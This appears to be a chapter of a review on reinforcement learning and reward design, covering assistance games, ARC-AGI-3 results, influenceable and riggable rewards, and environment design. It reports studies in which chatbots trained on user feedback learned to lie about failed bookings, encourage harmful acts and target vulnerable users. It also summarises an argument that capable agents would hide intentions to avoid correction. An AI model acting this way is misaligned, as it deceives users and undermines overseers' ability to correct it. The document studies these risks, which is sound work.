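| New criteria added during training | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Criteria written for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| Whole reward system revised | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final version of that system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

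All the rival methods made the model slightly worse at role-play. The last row shows that training the model on the final reward system from the beginning helped little, even though that system included all the revisions. Different faults need correcting at different stages, and a grader that separates poor answers from mediocre ones may give nearly equal marks once all the answers are fairly good. Writing better criteria in advance would not have replaced continued supervision.

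These experiments used small models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and some used cheap, already dated graders. The exact failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the best current systems would fail, but the gap between meeting the criteria and giving a good answer also appeared with strong graders.

### Judging a plan before its outcome

The researchers who taught the robot to do backflips could see the whole result within two seconds, but a minister comparing two plans for a lasting peace may have to choose twenty years before the outcome is known. Both a good plan and a merely persuasive one can contain clear prose, confident forecasts and answers to every obvious objection. Barak and Edelman had this kind of work in mind when they separated strategy from tasks that others can grade on their merits.

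AlphaZero also evaluated positions long before the end of a game. Its estimates became reliable because the results of finished games kept correcting them, but strategists have far fewer results to learn from. Suppose the plans a judge favours succeed 60 per cent of the time and those the judge rejects would succeed 40 per cent. Showing this difference reliably would take roughly a hundred plans of each kind, and governments rarely carry out the plans they reject.

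Optimisation makes the lack of results more serious. If a grader gives credit for covering allies, supplies and an exit, training will produce plans that cover all three, whether or not the plans would work. The closest available evidence is the medical answers that became more complete and less accurate, though nobody tested whether they helped patients recover. In those experiments, a better judge revealed the decline. Without one, developers can see the score rising but can't tell when quality has started to fall.

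Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no outside judge. They measure how closely the answers a model gives without seeing the criteria resemble those it gives when it can see them. In their experiments, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it could indicate when to stop training. But it still reflects the criteria and can't detect what they leave out.

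People learn strategy from imperfect judgement too. Staff college instructors mark plans that nobody will carry out, and young diplomats learn from seniors who succeeded partly by luck. If such judgements contain useful information, a machine can learn from them as well. Gao and colleagues' curves support this, because the gold score rose before it fell. The judge also doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, since recognising a good backflip is much easier than controlling the robot's joints to perform one.

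But a student officer may submit a few dozen plans, while a training run can generate hundreds of thousands for the same grader and reinforce whatever scores well. The student also meets rivals and events that expose some of the instructors' errors. Imperfect judgement is therefore a good reason to limit training against any one judge. Such training could still make a poor policy competent, and perhaps better than competent where good plans are easier to recognise than to devise.

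Models can also make the judges better. One model might check a plan's figures while another argues the enemy's side, which leaves the minister with narrower questions to decide. In a long plan, a person may overlook that a supply route crosses a river that floods every spring, but can easily confirm it once a model points it out. The results with graders give this some support. In medicine and in science, the strong grader cut the loss of overall quality by more than half, and the panel detected the remaining problems when asked for an overall judgement without the criteria. A policy trained against that overall judgement would probably come to exploit weaknesses in it too.

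Assistance is most useful for errors that somebody can verify now. It helps less with predicting whether the neighbour's next government will honour a treaty, because the minister and the model may share a mistaken belief. Early signs, such as whether refugees return in the first year, can help correct some of these judgements before the final outcome is known. But these signs are proxies for lasting peace, and a policy trained to produce them could bring refugees home before it is safe.

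## Acting when the goal is hidden

An agent trained with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons pursues the model's estimate of the goal as if it were correct. An agent can instead treat the goal as unknown and look for evidence about it while acting. That evidence may come from observing a person who knows the goal, or only from how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

### A reward that only one player knows

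An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a description of the goal that only the person knows. In a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the idea first appeared under other names. Alan Fern and colleagues wrote about "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote about "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016.

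At step t, the person takes action xₜ and the assistant takes action aₜ. Together they try to maximise

J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, xₜ, aₜ; θ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

The goal θ stays the same throughout an episode. The person can use θ to choose actions, while the assistant can use only the states and actions so far.

A chatbot trained on people's ratings can get a higher reward by misleading the people who rate it. In an assistance game, the assistant and the person share a reward that depends on the person's real goal, not on what the person believes about the result, so misleading the person gains the assistant nothing. The assistant also has a reason to find out what the goal is before doing anything that could greatly reduce the reward.

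In the full game, each player can adapt to the other. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify it by fixing a model of how the person behaves, which makes the person part of the environment. The task is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the full state is the pair (s, θ), and the assistant sees s. Each action x that the person takes is a clue to θ, and the assistant updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

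new b(θ) = b(θ) · P(x | s, θ) / Z

Z is the sum of b(θ) · P(x | s, θ) over all possible goals, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. P(x | s, θ), the chance that someone with goal θ would take action x, comes from the model of the person.

### Waiting, asking or acting at once

Suppose an engineer has to put up a building for an official who, as far as the engineer knows, is equally likely to want a school or a clinic. The right building gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives −10. The engineer can start now, wait one step to see what furniture the official orders, or spend that step asking, which gives a reward of −1 because it takes up the official's time. An official who wants a school orders desks first 80 per cent of the time, and one who wants a clinic orders beds first 80 per cent of the time. The discount factor is 0.9.

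If the official orders desks, the probability that the goal is a school rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Building a school then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the official orders beds instead, building a clinic has the same expected value.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 | 0 |
| Watch, then build | 0.9 × 6 | 5.4 |
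| Ask, then build | −1 + 0.9 × 10 | 8 |

Asking is the best choice because the answer improves the later decision by more than the penalty for asking, so the engineer doesn't need a separate rule about consulting people. If the penalty were 4, watching would be better, and an engineer who was already more than 90 per cent sure should build without asking or watching.

All this depends on the engineer's model of the official. If the official orders whatever is in stock, the furniture reveals nothing. An engineer with the wrong model still expects to earn 5.4 by watching, but earns 0 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, since an observer can infer a goal from behaviour only by assuming something about how the two are related.

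### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

With two possible goals, the belief is a single probability. Planning over beliefs quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible goals grows, and earlier experiments had fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house from blocks in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the blueprint.

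The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. A player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. That makes more than 20,000 actions, though few are possible at any given moment. The reward is 1 for a correct placement or removal and -1 for an incorrect one. The blueprints came from houses that people designed in an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging the foundation, with only a rough idea of the house, but decorating it requires much more information.

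PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when the blueprint was hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a block belongs somewhere, placing it earns 0.4 points on average but still loses a point three times in ten. The reward also depends on what the person does, and an episode can last 1,500 steps. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong, so the clearest pattern is that building loses points. Once the assistant stops building, it has little chance to learn when building would help.

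The researchers tried to improve PPO's performance by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding training on correct block placement. The best version built 7.2 per cent of the house. They warn that the reward change could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to obstruct the person so it could place the blocks itself.

### Separating prediction from planning

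PPO had to learn what the person wanted and how to act on it from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero, the researchers' algorithm, learns the two separately. It extends AlphaZero, whose search uses the rules of chess to determine where each move leads and who has won. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the blueprint, so the program has to predict both.

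Its network takes the history of the episode as input. Like AlphaZero's, it outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the return. It also predicts the person's next action and, for every location, the probability of each type of block in the finished house. These block predictions take 11,000 numbers, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

At each simulated step, the search chooses an action for the assistant, samples a likely action for the person and computes the resulting state. It then averages the reward over the predicted blueprints. A block with a 40 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.2, so the search tends to leave that location alone until the person's actions provide more evidence.

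After each batch of play, training corrects the move probabilities and the estimated return much as in AlphaZero. It also corrects the network's predictions of the person's actions and the blueprint by comparing them with what the person did and the true blueprint. The network therefore learns about houses from every episode, even if the assistant hardly built anything. An extra loss term keeps the goal predictions from changing too abruptly, because they tended to favor the houses the network had seen most recently.

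Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on new houses, with a simulated person who imitated recorded human play:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

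Search helped AssistanceZero by producing better examples to learn from. The last row rules out extra computation before each move as the reason it won. Training PPO's network to predict the blueprint as a side task wasn't enough, since no version built more than 2.8 per cent of the house. A version of AssistanceZero without memory contributed nothing.

### From simulated people to real ones

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may be useless to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two were reinforcement learning agents that built as efficiently as they could. They finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people, and predicted people's next actions poorly. Three other models imitated recordings of five people over 18 sessions. They predicted individual actions well, but their small errors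 accumulated, and the one trained on all the recordings finished only 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for people. Adding search to that model raised its figure to 75 per cent. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with search, and the worst with the two reinforcement learning agents.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation. One had learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as code-completion software predicts a programmer's next line. Another had further training on recordings of an experienced player helping someone. The simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 240 or 241 with the imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

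In the human study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the further-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human player's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong in the same way.

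The imitation baseline was weak because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. The researchers did not test RLHF, the method companies use to train chatbots. They thought it would be hard to apply because people can't easily judge whether a single step left was more helpful than a step up. The study is good evidence that assistance games can work on a large problem, but it doesn't show that they outperform RLHF.

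Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task drawn from a large collection, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, giving the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice. The assistant might learn to exploit a judge's errors, as models did with the graders in the previous section.

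### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, released in March 2026, were designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Unlike the assistant in Minecraft, the player cannot watch somebody who knows the goal. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions to a language model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply.

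Each game has several levels, and a level ends when the player meets a win condition written into the game's code. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine several rules. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They checked that random play would not get past the later levels, even in a million steps. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the other 110 are private so that developers can't train on them.

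A player of ARC-AGI-3 may take dozens of actions before completing a level and learning that they were the right ones. Rupf and colleagues' pretrained agent also had to discover its reward function by acting, but it received a numerical reward after every step.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a is the player's number of actions on a level and h is the number for a fairly efficient person playing for the first time, the score for a completed level is

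min(1.15, h/a)²

Someone who takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent, and someone who takes 100 gets 1 per cent. The count includes actions spent working out the goal as well as those spent achieving it. Unfinished levels earn nothing. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for a third. The score for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

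Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each game on their first attempt, not that a typical person would solve them all.

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10. A model that completed only the tutorial level of every game, at human speed, would have scored about 6.7 per cent. In a preview competition in 2025, a much simpler system scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored widely so that it might win by chance.

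### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 per cent on the private games used to test commercial models.

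Part of the problem was the way the models were connected to the games. In the standard test, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 could retain its reasoning and compress long histories, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

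Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure further without retraining any model. Their software has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. They used Claude Opus 4.8, reran the low-scoring games with a stronger model, and reached 99 per cent on the public games. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the foundation leaves them out of its official results.

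In September, GPT-6 Astra almost completed the private set as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 62.7 per cent in the standard test, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent when it could retain its reasoning, for about $19,000. The cheaper run still cost about $340 a game, whereas the foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Later models have improved on the standard score, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers results released on 4 December:

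| Model | Standard test | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

With its reasoning retained and at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes in a compact shorthand of its own, covering the objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

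OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning among the methods used to build the model. The result is therefore relevant to what reinforcement learning can achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that training. Because the games are private, the model can't have memorised their solutions, but it could have practised on similar games. The foundation believes such practice inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks, so it made the private games different from the public ones to limit the effect.

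Even so, neither PPO's failure in Minecraft nor the first ARC-AGI-3 scores showed a lasting limit on machines' ability to find unstated goals. Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded in Minecraft with a different algorithm and the same kind of reward. On ARC-AGI-3, better models and a way to retain their reasoning overcame the early difficulty within six months. Generals and diplomats also have to work out aims that nobody has stated, so machines' inability to do this was an argument against transfer from games to such work. That argument is now much weaker than it was in early 2026.

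### A definite goal and a check on it

Both cases had a definite goal to find. Every house had a blueprint, and the training program compared the assistant's predictions with it block by block. Every level of ARC-AGI-3 had a coded win condition, so a player with the wrong idea of the goal could see that the level had not ended. ARC Prize itself points out that the games' mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended.

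Suppose an assistant infers from a cabinet's decisions that ministers care more about reopening trade than about recovering a strip of borderland. The ministers can correct the assistant, as the Minecraft players did, but those players could see exactly what the finished house should look like, and the ministers have no such blueprint. Developers could train the assistant on simulated ministers with invented aims, and it might learn which questions are worth asking. How well it understood real ministers would depend on how closely the simulated ones resembled them. The builders who worked too efficiently show that training with an inaccurate model of people makes an assistant worse.

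Asking was worth 8 to the engineer because the official already knew which building to ask for. But an official may not have decided yet. If the official has no settled preference and is equally likely to want either building in the end, today's answer reveals nothing about the final choice, and asking is worth −1. The engineer would do better to dig foundations that suit both buildings and wait for a decision.

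## Objectives the agent can influence

An engineer whose client has not decided between a school and a clinic can wait for the decision or try to influence it. If the engineer's reward is the client's satisfaction and a clinic is easier to build well, the engineer has an incentive to persuade the client to want a clinic. The methods described earlier for handling changing rewards don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent doesn't cause the changes. This problem doesn't arise for AlphaZero, because no move on the board changes what counts as checkmate.

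### A person who changes along with the world

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a model for such cases, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds to the ordinary model a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition probabilities cover the person as well as the world:

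P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change the world, the person or both.

In one of their examples, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original views or returns him to them. Bob's original self values a step of conspiracy content at −100 and a step without it at 10. His believing self values them at 100 and −100. Three ways of scoring the same behaviour give these totals:

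| Plan | By initial preferences | By current preferences | By final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for two steps | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Show conspiracies for two steps | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| Do nothing for three steps | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Show conspiracies for three steps | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Scoring by Bob's initial preferences always favours leaving him alone, while scoring by his final preferences always favours converting him. If each step is scored by the preferences he holds at that step, the better choice depends on how many steps the system has. Over three steps, converting him is better because the two rewards of 100 he assigns as a believer outweigh the single −100 under his original preferences.

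In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, all three objectives lead to different behavior. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, even after he has become miserable. One that serves his preferences at each step leaves him alone. One that serves his final preferences encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back on the poetry with approval.

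Adding θ to the state, as goal-conditioned methods do with the goal, doesn't avoid the choice. The designer must still decide which θ to use to score each step, and choosing the current one means converting Bob. Once someone has chosen a way to score whole histories, a reward with memory can express it, as it can other goals that depend on the past. But there are several incompatible ways to score histories, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

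### Eight definitions of the best behaviour

Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates, including the three above:

| Definition | Whose preferences judge each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can entrench views the person would have outgrown |
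| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the agent | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the agent may not alter how preferences develop | It often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | It allows quick manipulation and prevents long-term planning |
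| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | It often allows only inaction |

Shortening the agent's planning horizon prevents harmful influence only in some cases. It works in Bob's case because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to change someone now for the sake of later reward. It fails with clickbait, which earns a click at once but loses the reader's trust later, so only an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. But a long horizon can also give the agent a reason to change people. For a person who can change once and irreversibly, Carroll and colleagues prove that an agent maximising real-time reward will bring the change about if the best average reward after the change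 is higher than the best without it and the agent's horizon is long enough.

Another example from the same paper suggests that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once nudged, she has more energy and is glad of it. The numbers in her example are exactly the same as in Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, yet any formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two alike. It is fair to object that the model leaves out what distinguishes them, such as whether the influence involved deception, but then someone has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the definitions in the table were meant to avoid that.

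The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows how a person's preferences would change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the choice remains difficult even with perfect information. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also suggest that the model could apply to the changing preferences of a group, such as a cabinet or an electorate.

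### When a learning process can be rigged

An agent that is still learning its reward while it acts has a related incentive, even if nobody's preferences change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will choose a career by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is easy and yields a reward of 10, while medicine is hard and yields 1.

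Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By asking the mother, the child chooses its own goal while appearing to learn it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Rigging can even make the agent waste reward. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point, and the career is worth 10 points if the goal is banker and 1 if it is doctor. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. Yet if the goal were fixed in advance, asking the father would be better because it avoids the cost. The child would get 10 instead of 9 with the banker goal, and 1 instead of 0 with the doctor goal.

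Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't push the result towards banking, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child still decides the career by choosing which parent to ask. An agent can exploit this kind of influence too. Say a program is about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its colour. Beforehand, it can press a button that swaps its reward, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so pressing the button doesn't rig the process on average. The program still presses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

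Only a stricter condition rules this out. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols, with μ for a possible environment and h for the complete history of what the agent has done and seen,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ

The agent's actions affect which evidence it sees, and therefore P(μ | h), but they don't affect P(R | μ). The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, since either parent's answer then reveals the same fact. An assistance game meets it by design, because the person's goal is fixed before the assistant acts.

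Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into one the agent cannot influence. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging the note achieves nothing. They tested this on a small grid where the agent can walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and where the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them, because until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely. It took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, but earned −0.1 by the correct standard. The converted agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

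The conversion has two drawbacks. The agent must work out what would have happened in circumstances that never occurred, and its goal can't reflect anything people learn by working with it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this means settling a great deal in advance. A government that wants to revise its aims during a war would therefore be asking for a process that is almost certainly riggable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

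### Chatbots trained on users' approval

These results describe what an ideal agent has reason to do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training produces such behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model its developer had trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users who rated its responses with a thumbs up or down. Each round of training made approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

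The model learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and wanted support. When a flight booking failed out of the user's sight, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because those who went ahead enjoyed the experience at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

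Only the last of these tricks comes close to changing the standard of success. The users who wanted support already held the preferences that the model exploited, and the travellers still wanted a flight but were wrong about whether they had one. But the undecided users gave different feedback because of something the model had led them to do. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulation of these users was unrealistic.

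The model also learned whom to manipulate. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the users seeking support would reward harmful encouragement. The model identified these users from hints in their backgrounds and behaved properly with everyone else. As a result, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

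Countermeasures helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

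Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, in conversations of one or two exchanges. Training on longer conversations was too unstable to show whether models would learn to manipulate users more gradually. Real people may respond differently from simulated ones, in either direction. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations that models had with humans and with simulated users. In the human conversations, more flattery from one side led to more from the other. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so in its next turn. Tests with simulated users may therefore miss an escalation that occurs with real people. The models in the 2024 experiments are far less capable than today's, so their rates of manipulation are a poor guide to current systems. The incentive doesn't depend on the model, and a more capable one would presumably be better at finding responses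 that exploit it.

### Rewards assembled from measurements

Measurements of the world might make a better reward than people's approval, which is easy to influence. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes that agents learn from "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of their actions. Examples include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits and a user's report that a cake was tasty. The paper observes that reinforcement learning had mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but had not progressed to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined ones. It also argues that training on experts' opinions of an action, given before anyone has seen its effects, prevents an agent from discovering strategies that the experts underrate.

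No single measurement captures what a user wants, so a neural network would combine several. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output one number. For a user who asks to get fitter, that number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination to improve satisfaction. The agent would thus learn mostly from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would correct how the network combined them.

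For a government, the measurements might be ceasefire violations, cross-border trade and the number of refugees returning. If refugees went home before it was safe, ministers could object and the network would give that number less weight. This would improve on a reward fixed at the start, because people could correct a bad proxy after seeing its effects. Silver and Sutton expect such corrections to stop an agent told to make paperclips well before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

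The plan still depends on user satisfaction, which Silver and Sutton say can be seen as the agent's overall objective. An agent can raise satisfaction by making the user fitter or by persuading the user to be content with less. Using measurements doesn't remove the incentive to persuade if the user's satisfaction determines how much each measurement counts.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align this kind of agent with human intentions, raises the more basic objection that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved, though Byrnes agrees that agents learning from experience will become extremely capable. In Byrnes's view, choosing flexibly among reward functions doesn't help, because every reward the network could build from such measurements would give a sufficiently capable agent dangerous aims. For example, a fitness agent that could get away with it would do best by forcing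 its user to exercise.

Byrnes also expects correction by trial and error to work for quite a while and then fail. A capable planner would foresee that people might change its reward or switch it off, and would plan around that as with any other obstacle, for instance by hiding its intentions. An agent can also act on a mistaken estimate of what is valuable, and later correction can't undo an irreversible action.

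Much depends on whether people can correct an agent's reward faster than the agent learns to avoid correction. Developers have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, since an agent that games its rewards is less useful. But a correction can fail without any foresight on the model's part, as in the booking experiment, where the filter removed the lies it could recognise and training then produced behaviour it could not recognise. Byrnes believes there is probably a reward function that would make such agents care about people, but that nobody has found it. The objection concerns agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and applies less directly to language models, which get much of their behaviour from imitating human writing.

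### Changing the standard and meeting it

The experiments suggest that an agent can learn to shift the standard by which people judge it, at least with simulated users and over short conversations. Once the standard has shifted, a higher reward doesn't establish whether the agent has succeeded.

Suppose a government sets out to recover a strip of borderland, with an AI adviser trained on ministers' approval ratings. A year later the ministers say they needed a demilitarised zone all along, and they rate the adviser highly. The adviser may have shown them accurate forecasts of the losses involved in recovering the strip. It may instead have exaggerated those losses, or praised the zone at every meeting until they agreed. The approval rating is the same in each case. Human advisers do all of these things too, and leaders have often redefined victory to fit what they had achieved.

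Influencing an adversary doesn't raise the same problem. If the government wants its neighbour to drop a claim to the strip, changing the neighbour's mind is a means to that end, and the government still judges the result by its own preferences. The neighbour's attitude can be part of the environment's state, like the position of its army. An agent could therefore learn to undermine an opponent's political will, which Goldfarb and Lindsay regard as a way to "change the problem", without being able to change its own objective.

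The government could write down its own aims at the outset and judge the adviser by those, but it would penalise the adviser for telling it something true that changed its mind. It could instead accept only results that are better than doing nothing by both its original and its revised aims. A settlement that returned half the strip and reopened the border crossing might pass this test. But in a war, many plans give up one aim for another and would fail. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline, because the neighbour may take the rest of the strip in the meantime.

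## Training on generated tasks and goals

An AI adviser trained on a single border dispute may learn habits that suit only that dispute. If it trained on millions of tasks with different goals, it couldn't rely on the peculiarities of any one task, and it might learn skills that carry over to new ones. Open-ended learning trains agents this way, on a stream of new tasks with no final task to master. It varies the goals as well, whereas in AlphaZero's self-play only the opponent changed.

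Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training. An agent learns nothing from a maze that it can already solve or that has no way through. It is hard to find tasks between these extremes, and the set of such tasks changes as the agent improves.

### Choosing tasks by regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced unsupervised environment design, a general approach to generating training tasks. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program chooses the settings to suit the agent's current ability. Random settings rarely produce a structured maze, and settings chosen to make the agent fail tend to put the goal out of reach.

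Dennis and colleagues instead choose tasks by regret, which here means how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return on a task. Nobody knows the best return for a newly generated maze, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. If θ stands for the settings and U for an agent's return,

regret(θ) = U(second agent, θ) − U(learner, θ)

The program that makes the tasks and the second agent both train to increase this number, and the learner trains to reduce it. Suppose that reaching the goal quickly earns 1 and slower routes earn less:

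| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Long detour around a wall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task-maker is rewarded only for the detour. Once the learner has mastered detours, the regret on them also falls to zero, and the task-maker has to find harder tasks.

Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimises worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that the scores for success and failure are far enough apart. Every success must score higher than every failure, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread within either. Scores of 8 to 10 for success and 0 to 2 for failure meet this condition. The guarantee doesn't cover peace settlements whose value ranges evenly from 0 to 10, because there is no such gap.

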